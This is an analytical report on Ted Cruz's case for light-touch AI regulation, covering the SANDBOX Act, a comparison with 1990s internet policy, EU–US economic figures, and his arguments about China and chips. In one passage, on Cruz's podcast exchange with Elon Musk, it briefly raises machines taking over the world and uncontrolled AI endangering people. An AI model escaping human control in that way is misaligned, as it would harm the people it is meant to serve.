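# Ted Cruz's case for light-touch AI policy modeled on 1990s internet regulation

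## What Cruz argues and what he proposes

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, argues that the United States should govern artificial intelligence the way it governed the internet in the 1990s, with few new rules, reliance on existing laws, and narrow statutes against specific, proven harms. He calls this "light-touch" regulation. Cruz has drawn the comparison since at least 2023, and in September 2025 he turned it into a legislative program. By the autumn of 2026 he was also negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators at the time wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

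Cruz's views carry weight because he chairs the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and a chairman largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. He has held the post since January 2025 and was previously the committee's senior minority member. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, found that about 37 percent of all AI bills in the current Senate fell under the committee's jurisdiction, compared with 16 and 9 percent for the next two busiest committees. Kraus also credits Cruz with steering through the only major AI bill that Congress had passed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

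### The argument in five steps

Cruz gave the fullest version of his case on May 8, 2025, in his opening statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, for which the official record is *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He gave a shorter version that autumn at Axios and Politico events, in remarks that appear in the committee's *We Must Do Both*.

1. Washington left the internet of the 1990s largely alone. Cruz credits President Clinton and Congress together, and points to the deregulation of telecommunications in 1996 and a moratorium on internet taxes in 1998.
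2. Europe regulated the internet heavily. Cruz describes a European system of "prior approval", in which a product needs official permission before release.
3. This difference explains America's economic lead. By his figures the two economies were almost identical in size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, a gap he puts down almost entirely to technology and shale energy.
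4. AI today is in the position the internet was in then. Cruz speaks of a "fork in the road" between entrepreneurial freedom and European command and control.
5. Losing the AI race to China would be worse than the risks of light rules. Cruz expects the winner's values to spread with its technology, so that a Chinese victory would make AI a tool of surveillance and control.

Cruz seldom explicitly compares the danger of losing to China with the dangers of AI, the last step of his argument. He usually describes a Chinese victory as intolerable and the gravest dangers of AI as speculation, and leaves his listeners to weigh the two. But his argument needs the comparison, because someone could accept everything he says about the 1990s and still think AI is dangerous enough to be worth slowing down.

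### How Cruz built the case

In September 2023 Cruz was in the minority, and some of his colleagues were proposing licenses for AI developers. In his written statement for a subcommittee hearing on transparency, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, he mostly argued for delay: "let's pause before we regulate." He objected to licensing, to a new agency for policing computer code, and to compulsory impact assessments before anyone could use an AI system. AI, he wrote, "is computer code developed by humans", and he compared the alarm about it to past panics over automobiles, typewriters and weaving machines. He granted that AI carries some risks, but doubted that the ones he had heard about from colleagues, which were misinformation, discrimination and security, were "even worthy of new regulation." China was already part of his case, and he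 said he had been warning against ceding leadership in AI since 2016, when he held what he calls the first congressional hearing on the subject.

The economic claim grew more prominent in 2024, when Cruz and Phil Gramm, an economist and former Republican senator from Texas, published an op-ed titled "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash". According to Kraus, it opens by praising Clinton's "hands-off approach" to the early internet, which Cruz and Gramm credit with extraordinary growth. At a July hearing on privacy and AI, Cruz put the American lead over the European Union at "nearly 50 percent", in remarks that the Senate Commerce Committee titled *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*.

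Later the same month, at a committee markup, where members amend and vote on bills, Cruz added a charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies bend rules to their own advantage. In his remarks, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that AI companies advertise their products as uniquely dangerous, then place former employees in government to write the frameworks and bills, then applaud the new bureaucracy, which shields them from smaller competitors. He dismissed the existential dangers as "all theoretical" because nobody had yet seen AI do such damage. But he also listed cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the risks that Congress could guard against immediately, as long as legislation stayed "incremental and targeted."

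By the May 8, 2025 hearing, Cruz was committee chairman and President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and executives from the chipmaker AMD, the cloud company CoreWeave and Microsoft. In his opening statement, Cruz attacked voluntary measures as well as binding ones. He called government guidance documents on best practice "something out of Orwell" and said the country "cannot allow regulation, even the supposedly benign kind, to choke innovation or adoption." Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation" and rejected even testing regimes that others would describe as light-touch. Cruz therefore uses "light-touch" to mean less government activity than the term usually implies.

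That summer Cruz tried to stop states from regulating AI. The House had passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Cruz tried to get the moratorium through the Senate by tying it to $42 billion in broadband funding, as Hendrix and Lennett (2025) recount in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*. A compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would have shortened the moratorium to five years, but she withdrew, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

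On September 10, 2025, Cruz released a written framework and a bill. He defended both later that month in *Will AI's Future be American?*, an op-ed for RealClearWorld. "Thankfully, we have a playbook that works," he wrote, referring to the internet policy of the 1990s.

### What light touch means in practice

Cruz argues that existing law already covers AI. In the op-ed he lists criminal, contract, tort, child safety and consumer protection law, and he cites the AI cases now before the courts as evidence that judges can adapt old law to new technology. He calls AI-specific state laws, such as those in Colorado and California, "needlessly duplicative and punitive." Under his proposal, developers would not need a license or face a new regulator.

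Cruz wants narrow statutes to fill gaps in existing law, and his usual example is the Take It Down Act. He introduced the bill in 2024 with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The law targets people who publish intimate images of others without consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated, and it requires online platforms to remove such an image once the victim notifies them. Cruz told the Axios and Politico audiences that deepfakes of this kind had risen by more than 3,000 percent in a year and that over 95 percent of the victims were women or teenage girls. The law fits his approach closely because it addresses a harm that was already happening to identifiable victims, and platforms have to act only after a complaint. It does not require anyone to inspect an image generator before its release. This approach would be much harder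 to apply to a harm that has not happened yet, or one that no later remedy could undo.

The September framework has five parts, which Cruz calls pillars. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* and Kraus describe them.

| Pillar | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Unleash American innovation and long-term growth | A federal regulatory sandbox; faster permits for AI infrastructure; access to federal datasets for training models |
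| Protect free speech in the age of AI | An end to what Cruz calls government censorship; new AI goals for the National Institute of Standards and Technology; resistance to foreign censorship of Americans |
| Prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation | Clearer federal standards, probably overriding state AI laws; opposition to "excessive" foreign regulation of Americans |
| Stop nefarious uses of AI against Americans | Measures against impersonation scams and fraud; wider protection of schoolchildren from sexual deepfakes |
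| Defend human value and dignity | More attention to bioethics in federal policy; opposition to AI-driven eugenics |

The pillars vary widely in how developed they are, and only the sandbox came with a bill. The third pillar depends on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, but Roll Call reported that Cruz did not say what the federal standard would contain. Kraus finds the bioethics recommendations ambiguous and wonders what the fourth pillar would add for schoolchildren, whom the Take It Down Act already protects.

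### The SANDBOX Act

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under temporary waivers of certain rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* recounts that Britain opened one for financial technology in 2016 and that Arizona, Wyoming and Utah followed. Cruz presents his federal version as modeled on the Clinton years, although Zweifel-Keegan points out that the internet never had a sandbox in the 1990s. Cruz describes Clinton-era restraint as mainly a decision not to write new rules, whereas a sandbox suspends rules that agencies have already adopted.

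The case for doing so is that outdated rules stay in force. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, which supports the bill, cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated. Cruz says rules on electronic medical records keep American developers from building tools that could save lives, while AI-driven stroke diagnosis in Britain helped to triple the share of patients who regained functional independence. Kraus collected requests that business groups and think tanks had sent to the White House, which suggest what companies might ask for. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed to transport rules that assume a human driver.

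Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a company would apply to the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, naming each rule it wants waived or modified and explaining why the benefits outweigh the risks. Those risks would have to include harm to health and safety, unfair or deceptive trade practices, and "economic damage", which the bill defines as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. On its face, that definition excludes purely financial loss.

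The Director would have 14 days to pass the application to every agency that enforces one of the rules. Each agency would then have 90 days to approve or refuse it, with one possible 30-day extension, and would have to explain any refusal in writing. If an agency misses the deadline, the Director presumes it has no objection and may proceed. Public Citizen, in *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*, calls this an automatic waiver. The wording is somewhat weaker, since the Director "may" proceed, but an overstretched agency that missed the deadline would still lose its chance to object.

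If an agency refused a waiver, the company could appeal to the Director, who would decide within 60 days whether the company had addressed the agency's concerns. The Director could then grant the waiver over the agency's objection. The Director could also propose waivers on the office's own initiative. If agencies rejected one of these proposals, Kraus notes, the office could appeal and rule on its own appeal.

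A waiver would take effect only after the company signed an agreement on how it would reduce the risks. The company would have to report any harmful incident within 72 hours and tell consumers publicly that it was operating under the program. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The Director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaking its agreement. Every year the Director would also send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal. Congress could act on the list through a fast-track procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster, which could turn a temporary exemption into permanent law.

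The program could waive almost any federal regulation or guidance document, including regulations that Congress had expressly ordered an agency to write. It could not waive federal statutes or state laws. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for actual damages, and companies could still be prosecuted for any offense not listed in the waiver. The bill was still pending when Kraus wrote in January 2026.

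Critics object most to the White House's role. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, warns that the administration could "pick winners and losers" and favor companies whose chief executives donate to Trump. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* predicts "nearly limitless exemptions" for individual businesses. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 labor, consumer and public interest groups, says that overriding the agencies would discard their expertise, and calls the bill "a moratorium by another name."

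Cruz answered at the September 10 hearing, in remarks that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*. He said a sandbox is "NOT a free pass", because people who build or use AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else." That is only partly true of the bill. A company with a waiver would be exempt from rules that still bind its competitors, though the general law would apply to both. His reply also doesn't address the charge of favoritism, which concerns who hands out the exemptions. His argument about regulatory capture is a better answer. He says in the op-ed that complicated rules also play favorites, by helping "Big Tech, with its armies of lawyers and lobbyists", and a small company might gain more from a waiver than a large one.

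The bill limits favoritism in some ways but leaves room for it in others. The Director would have to publish the criteria for assessing risk after public comment, and name every recipient in an annual report to Congress. Any company could apply to use a waiver that the Director had proposed. The bill has no such provision for waivers that companies request themselves, so a rival would have to file its own application and might get a different answer. The bill expressly allows courts to review several decisions, including an agency's ruling on an application and the revocation of a waiver. It does not list the Director's rulings on appeal, where the White House would overrule an agency.

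## What Washington did in the 1990s and whether it explains America's lead

### Three measures from the Clinton years

Cruz's account starts from real policies. Between 1996 and 1998, Congress and the Clinton White House adopted the three that defenders of light-touch policy usually cite: a telecommunications act, a policy paper on internet commerce, and a ban on certain internet taxes.

President Clinton signed the *Telecommunications Act of 1996* on February 8 of that year. Its stated purpose was to "promote competition and reduce regulation". It did both, but it promoted competition partly by regulating established local telephone companies. They had to connect rivals to their networks at any technically feasible point, with a quality at least equal to what they gave themselves. They also had to rent out parts of those networks at "just, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory" rates. Most people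 then reached the internet over a telephone line, so these duties fell on the companies that controlled internet access.

The same act contained Section 230, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post and from liability for removing objectionable material in good faith. Congress declared a policy of keeping the online market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", but left federal criminal law and intellectual property law in force. A small company could therefore host millions of posts without paying lawyers to review them.

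But the same act, which Clinton signed, also tried to severely restrict online speech. It made posting "indecent" material that a minor could see a crime punishable by up to two years in jail and a $250,000 fine, according to the ACLU, which challenged the law. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* notes that the Supreme Court unanimously struck down these provisions in 1997. Some of the freedom that Cruz credits to Clinton and Congress therefore came from the Court.

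Cruz told audiences in September 2025, in remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, that Clinton "signed into law an executive order" on the internet. Clinton actually signed the White House's *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), addressed to the heads of departments and agencies, on July 1, 1997. In a second *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce*, Clinton (1998) called it "my Directive". The mistake is small because a president can instruct agencies by memorandum much as by executive order, though neither is a statute.

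The memorandum put into effect the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which the White House released the same day. Much of the Framework resembles Cruz's argument. It said that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions, and that any necessary law should be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". Clinton's officials warned that rules written for a particular technology would probably be out of date by the time they passed. They also wanted agencies to revise or eliminate existing rules that hindered online commerce, which gives the SANDBOX Act some precedent in Clinton-era policy even though there were no regulatory sandboxes in the 1990s.

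Yet the Framework still called for government action in several areas. The administration wanted new copyright treaties and a law governing how police obtained the keys to encrypted messages. It called consumer protection an area "where government action is appropriate" and warned companies that it might step in if they failed to protect children's data. Clinton also ordered officials to encourage, within twelve months, industry codes of conduct on privacy and rating and filtering systems for parents. Cruz opposes even voluntary guidance, so he would have had to object to a good part of the program he now praises.

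The last of the three measures, the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998), was narrower. It barred states and local governments from taxing internet access and from imposing "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021) explains that a multiple tax arises when two jurisdictions tax the same transaction and neither gives credit for what the other has collected. The ban initially ran for three years, with an exception for existing taxes on access, according to the Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016). Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. States kept the rest of their taxing power, and the act did not stop them from regulating online businesses. The act is a precedent for preemption, but it preempted much less than a moratorium on state AI laws would.

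### Other rules from the same period

Kraus lists three counterexamples to the idea that early internet policy was uniformly hands-off. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. It also protected platforms from damages for their users' copyright infringement if they removed the material after a valid complaint. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), enacted the same month, requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

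The third is the antitrust case that the Justice Department and a group of states brought against Microsoft in May 1998. A trial judge ordered the company's breakup in 2000. An appeals court reversed that order but agreed that Microsoft had illegally defended its monopoly in operating systems, largely through its campaign against the Netscape web browser. The settlement that followed required Microsoft to share technical information with rival software makers and to let computer manufacturers promote competing products.

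Some of Cruz's allies tell the story with fewer qualifications than he does. Stephen Moore, a former economic adviser to Trump, writes in *For America to Win the AI Race, Keep Government's Hands Off* (2025) that Washington kept internet startups "regulation-, tax- and lawsuit-free". But his example of healthy competition, Netscape giving way to companies such as Microsoft, ended up in court.

Cruz can reasonably argue that antitrust and COPPA fit his definition of light touch, because antitrust was existing law and COPPA was a narrow statute aimed at a specific problem. None of these rules required a company to get a regulator's permission before launching a website, so the record supports him on what was probably the most important point for a startup. It doesn't support the broader idea that Washington waited for proven harm before acting, since Congress passed COPPA when commercial websites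 were only a few years old.

### Did Europe choose prior approval?

European law generally prohibited prior approval requirements for online services, contrary to Cruz's description. Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000), headed "Principle excluding prior authorisation", bars member states from making anyone obtain permission, or meet a requirement with the same effect, before starting an online service. The exceptions are telecommunications licenses and general approval schemes that do not single out online business. A bank, for instance, still needed a banking license to operate on the web.

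Articles 12 to 14 of the directive also shield companies from liability for other people's information that they transmit, temporarily store or host. A host keeps this protection if it removes illegal material promptly after learning of it. Article 15 forbids governments from requiring these companies to monitor everything that passes through their systems. Section 230 is more generous, because an American platform can usually leave a defamatory post online after a complaint without becoming liable. The two systems look much alike on copyright, though.

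European companies faced some duties that American federal law did not impose in this form, such as identifying themselves, labeling advertisements and explaining the steps of an online purchase. But under Article 3, a company that obeyed the law where it was based could generally serve customers across the union, with exceptions for copyright and consumer contracts, among others. Governments had until January 2002 to put the directive into national law, so it is not evidence of how each European country treated online businesses in the 1990s.

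Cruz could make a better case from privacy law. The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive allowed companies to process personal data only on one of six legal grounds, such as consent or the performance of a contract. Article 18 required them to notify a national authority before most automated processing, although governments could simplify or waive this for low-risk uses. When processing posed "specific risks" to people's rights, Article 20 also required the authority or a data protection official to examine the plans before the work began.

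That is close to prior approval for some uses of data. However, notification is different from permission, and the directive applied to personal data in every industry, including insurance and mail order. Cruz is right that Europe regulated privacy earlier and more heavily than the United States, but wrong to describe this as a general system of permits for the internet.

### How large is the gap?

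Cruz's claim that the American and European Union economies were about equal in 1993 is accurate. In current dollars, the United States and the 27 countries now in the EU each produced a little under $7 trillion that year. This comparison uses the World Bank series that the St. Louis Federal Reserve publishes in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for the European Union* (2025). In 1993 the EU had only twelve members, including Britain, but their combined output was also about $7 trillion.

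His figure for today's American lead, more than 50 percent, was about right for 2024, the last full year before he spoke, but it was soon too high. Trading Economics' *European Union* (2026) gives the World Bank's figure for European output in 2025 as $21.2 trillion, which puts the American lead at around 45 percent. Statistics Times (2026) reports International Monetary Fund projections for 2026 of $31.8 trillion for America and $22.5 trillion for Europe, a lead of 41 percent. The lead narrowed because the euro rose against the dollar, which made the same European output worth more dollars, and not because Europe outgrew America.

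Economists often avoid this problem by using purchasing power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each place. On that basis, the projected American lead for 2026 is only 5 percent. The lead in output per head is larger, but it has shrunk since 1993. HistorySaid's *European Union*, a compilation of World Bank data, lists European output per head that year as $16,205 at purchasing power parity, against about $26,400 in the United States. For 2024 it lists $63,585 and $85,810. The American advantage per person therefore fell from 63 percent to 35 percent.

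| American output divided by EU output (27 current members) | 1993 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, current dollars | about 1.0 | 1.41 (2026, projected) |
| Whole economy, purchasing power parity | about 1.0 | 1.05 (2026, projected) |
| Per head, current dollars | about 1.65 | about 1.85 (2026, projected) |
| Per head, purchasing power parity | 1.63 | 1.35 (2024) |

The rows are consistent once population is taken into account. The ratio of two economies' total output equals the ratio of their output per head multiplied by the ratio of their populations. In 1993 the United States had about 260 million people and today's EU countries had about 420 million, so total output was about the same even though American output per head was much higher. Since then the American population has grown by roughly 30 percent and the European one by 6 or 7 percent. That difference, which internet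 policy could hardly have caused, alone accounts for about three fifths of the change in the current-dollar ratio.

Adding Britain to the EU in both years changes the starting and finishing points, but the shift between them is similar. On that basis, the American economy went from about 12 percent smaller than the EU's to about 20 percent larger. The EU's eastern members matter more for the figures per head, because countries such as Poland were poor in 1993 and have been catching up since.

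The purchasing-power figures may understate how far Europe has fallen behind. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, used constant prices in his 2024 report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*. By that measure, the gap in total output doubled from about 15 percent in 2002 to 30 percent in 2023. The gap per head, adjusted for purchasing power, grew only from 31 to 34 percent. The measures probably differ partly because America's output grew fastest in technology, where prices fell quickly and European buyers benefited too.

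America has grown faster, but Cruz has chosen the measure that makes the difference look largest. He also credits cheap oil and gas from American shale, which have nothing to do with Section 230. Draghi found that European companies were paying four to five times as much for natural gas as American ones. Even by Cruz's own account, only part of the gap can be evidence for light-touch internet policy.

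### The case that policy made the difference

Technology companies are a better test than total output, and the American lead in them is enormous. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, has defended the causal claim in more detail than Cruz. He writes in the institute's *Winning the AI Future* (2025) that the United States and Europe were "on roughly equal footing" in talent and innovation three decades ago, and that nobody knew who would lead the internet revolution. By his figures, 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are now American, and the United States has 75 percent of the world's unicorns (private startups worth at least $1 billion) by value, compared with 3 percent for Europe.

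Thierer attributes this to "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try something without first asking a regulator. In his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, he argued that American policy let personal computing and the internet be "born free", which gave entrepreneurs and investors a green light. He asked legislators to imagine a founder in a dorm room or garage who must deal with hundreds of definitions, compliance duties and liability threats before building anything. Large companies can absorb the costs, but the founder may never start, and a company that never existed doesn't appear in the data. This is the strongest part of his case because it explains how modest rules could do more damage than compliance costs suggest.

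The dates weaken his argument somewhat. Amazon, Yahoo, eBay and Netscape were all in business before the Telecommunications Act, and Microsoft, Apple, Intel and Oracle were much older. America also had the largest venture capital industry in the world, and its government had paid for the research behind the internet. "Equal footing" therefore overstates Europe's starting position. Thierer can reply that the laws of 1996 to 1998 protected a freedom that already existed in practice. Congress found in Section 230 that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation". That reply is plausible, but it makes the policy's effect harder to measure, because no law marks when the policy began.

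Economists have measured the effects of some later European rules, and the results partly support Thierer. In 2011 Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker published *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, a study of 9,596 banner campaigns and 3.3 million survey responses. In each campaign, some web users, chosen at random, saw the advertisement and others did not, and both groups then answered a survey about whether they intended to buy the product. After European countries adopted privacy laws under the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive, the increase in purchase intent from seeing an advertisement fell by about 65 percent in Europe relative to other countries. Europeans who visited websites outside Europe showed no such drop, which suggests that the laws, rather than a change in European tastes, were responsible.

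In a 2012 study of how investors reacted to the same directive, Harvard Business School economist Josh Lerner compared venture capital for online advertising companies in Europe and the United States before and after 2002. He estimated that the European companies lost about $249 million in investment over eight and a half years. That is a real loss to a young industry that paid for many free services, but it is tiny beside the value of the American technology sector. Lerner measured only direct investment in online advertising, so his estimate would miss losses at companies in other fields that depended on advertising.

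The largest measured effects come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the stricter privacy law that replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. This is good evidence that regulation can suppress the small experiments Thierer cares about. But Google and Facebook had already dominated their markets for years when GDPR took effect. Kraus argues that most European technology law likewise came too late to explain why the American giants emerged.

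### Other explanations for Europe's weakness

Draghi agrees with Cruz about the importance of technology. European output per hour worked rose to 95 percent of the American level by 1995 but has since fallen below 80 percent. Draghi blames the decline mainly on Europe's failure to profit from the first wave of the internet. He found that productivity growth outside the technology sector was broadly similar in Europe and America over the past twenty years. He also criticizes European regulation, counting around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

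But Draghi also gives much of the blame to a lack of capital and to a market that remains divided along national lines. European funds raise about 5 percent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 percent for American funds. Of 147 unicorns founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. Founders who could raise money and reach customers more easily in America had reason to leave regardless of how Europe regulated their websites.

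Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, rejects the regulatory explanation more directly in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She points instead to Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and fear of failure, and weaker record of attracting foreign talent. Because these conditions existed before Europe's major digital laws, she concludes that copying American leniency would not have given Europe its own Google.

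Labor law may matter too. A 2016 study by Eric Bartelsman, Pieter Gautier and Joris de Wind found that risky, innovative sectors were smaller in countries where firing workers was more expensive. Companies that experiment with new technology need to be able to cut staff if the experiment fails. In their model, firing costs account for a considerable part of Europe's productivity slowdown since 1995.

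*Americans Do IT Better*, a 2012 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, came closer to holding regulation constant by comparing companies operating in the same European countries. American-owned companies got more productivity out of their computers than other multinationals did, and companies that Americans took over improved afterwards. The researchers attributed most of the advantage to tougher management of staff, including promotion and dismissal. Since all these companies had to follow European internet rules, the rules cannot account for the difference between them. However, the study covers businesses that use technology, so it is weaker evidence on why Europe produced so few that sell it.

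Thierer's side can answer that bankruptcy and employment laws are also regulations, and that Europe's market is divided largely by differing rules. Kraus considers this the better form of Cruz's argument, since a European startup that wants to expand may face 27 legal systems and many languages. This argument supports Cruz's preference for one national AI policy over fifty state policies. But a single strict standard would also end fragmentation, and the European Union adopted its e-commerce directive partly for that purpose. Europe's experience therefore supports uniform rules more strongly than it supports having few rules.

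## The warnings about China, Europe and California

### The race with China

Cruz warns on economic, military and moral grounds that strict rules would make the United States lose its lead in AI to China. This warning does not depend on his history of Europe, since someone who doubts that light rules created America's internet giants could still share it.

In an interview after the May 2025 hearing, Cruz said that "the winner will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily" (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz after Sam Altman hearing*). He expects AI to change the economy at least as much as the internet did, so the leading country would see gains like those he credits to American internet companies. He did not explain how a lead in AI would bring military power.

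Cruz developed the moral argument further in his September 2025 op-ed, citing a Chinese plan to embed AI in 90 percent of the country's economy by 2030 and predicting that the Communist Party would use it to tighten control over people's lives. Townhall (2026) quotes a June 2026 post in which he contrasted free speech with "Chinese values of surveillance, espionage, propaganda, and social control." Chinese law gives his argument some support. Since 2023 it has required companies offering generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and a Chinese model could carry that censorship abroad. But values spread through the products people use, and foreign companies might adopt a cheap Chinese model even if an American laboratory had a better one.

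Cruz's best-known line about the AI race with China is a joke. On his podcast *Verdict* in 2025, he asked Elon Musk how likely machines were to take over the world. Musk said "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within ten years (Government Technology). Cruz replied that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese" (transcript in PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*). He repeated the line to Politico in September 2026 (Nellis, 2026, *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*).

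The joke makes sense only if the robots obey their owners, but Cruz had asked about machines taking over. A machine nobody controls would endanger Americans whichever country built it. Nellis, a critic of Cruz who founded and sold an AI company, would rather negotiate a pact with China. Jodey Arrington, a Republican congressman from Texas, rejects international governance of AI because he does not trust China to comply, according to Foxhall and Dey (2026) in *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*.

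### Does leading mean regulating less?

Cruz argues that rules delay American developers while Chinese rivals keep working, and that much delay would erase the small American lead. Sam Altman told him at the 2025 hearing that the United States was ahead but that China was not far behind. In July 2024, in remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz said China was happy to let Congress do "the work of handicapping the American AI industry for it."

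Kraus answers that some rules help America compete. His examples are the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories, and the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to contain location-tracking features so that officials could detect smuggling. These examples show that a country can lead in AI by adding rules, but not that safety rules for developers would help, because neither measure slows down an American company training a model. A more direct answer to Cruz would be that constraints on AI companies increase public trust and therefore adoption, but Kraus raises this only as a possibility.

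Cruz voted against the CHIPS Act, which passed the Senate 64 to 33 (The Texas Tribune, *Semiconductor subsidies bill backed by top Texas Republicans passes in U.S. House*, 2022). In a statement from his office, he called reliance on foreign chips "a serious vulnerability" but objected to "corporate welfare" and said he would rather use tax incentives. He later worked with Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, on a law that exempted some subsidized factories from federal environmental review. He therefore accepts that the government should help America compete in chips, though he prefers to do it through tax incentives and faster permits.

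China's 2023 rules require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public AI services that could influence opinion, and in practice companies need clearance before they launch a chatbot. That is closer to prior approval than anything Europe required of websites. Chinese developers have nevertheless become America's main competitors, which makes China an awkward example for Cruz. He could reply that these rules serve censorship and exempt research that companies do not release to the public, or that China would have advanced faster without them. Still, China's progress shows that a country can regulate AI products strictly and remain competitive.

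Chris Hyams, the former chief executive of the job site Indeed, pointed to China's strict rules in a debate with Arrington that Foxhall and Dey describe. He said much Chinese innovation builds on American models because American companies have far more computing power. If America slowed down, he argued, China would slow down with it, like a water skier behind a motorboat. Cruz himself has complained that China uses open-source AI to catch up. But Hyams's comparison holds only while China depends on American work. A long American pause would give Chinese companies time and a reason to develop more on their own.

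### Where Cruz stands on chip exports

Export controls are the most direct way to slow China down, because they limit its developers' computing power. Cruz has opposed at least one broad set of controls, the "AI diffusion rule", which the Biden administration issued in its last days. It would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Cruz said the plan "would have handed over key markets to China", according to MeriTalk, and he welcomed President Trump's decision to rescind it. His objection concerned sales to other countries, especially allies. The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China* notes that a month earlier the Trump administration had imposed new licensing requirements on certain AI chips bound for China.

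His position on sales to China itself is less clear. In July 2026 senators were considering several export bills as part of the annual defense bill, according to an article posted by Sen. Banks's office (2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a say in chip sales to countries such as China and temporarily ban sales of the most advanced chips. Pressure grew that autumn, according to *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026). In December Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, acknowledged under oath that third parties had smuggled systems containing its chips into China.

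Cruz defended Huang. "We will lose the AI race without NVIDIA", he said on his podcast, as quoted in *You are not a China hawk if you're taking a chainsaw to NVIDIA* (2026). Political Wire's *Ted Cruz Defends Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes a similar line, "crippling Nvidia is not standing up to China." He doesn't take a position on a particular export bill in either remark.

Some policy analysts share his worry about hurting American chipmakers. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* criticizes a proposal to put American customers ahead of Chinese ones, arguing that it would restrict even older chips that pose no threat to national security. Supporters of controls think that denying China computing power matters more than Nvidia's sales. Hyams attributes America's lead to its advantage in computing power, which supports their view.

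### What Europe's AI Act requires

In late 2024 Cruz also alleged that foreigners were bringing European regulation to America. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) describes his request that the Justice Department investigate whether foreign organizations had broken the law by failing to register as foreign agents. He singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that had co-hosted a policy conference in San Francisco. Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on 'onerous' AI policy* (2024) quotes the warning in his letter about "radical regulations on American companies".

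The European Union's AI Act, adopted that year, regulates AI mainly by how it is used. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most software. The heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers, or serve as safety components in medical devices. Developers of these systems must manage risks throughout the systems' life, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, and design the systems so that a person can oversee them.

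Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must also complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets these requirements. For most of the uses listed in the act, the developer does this itself. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed independent certification. Cruz's phrase "prior approval" therefore fits part of the AI Act, and fits better than it did for Europe's early internet rules. But most developers of high-risk systems will not need an official's permission.

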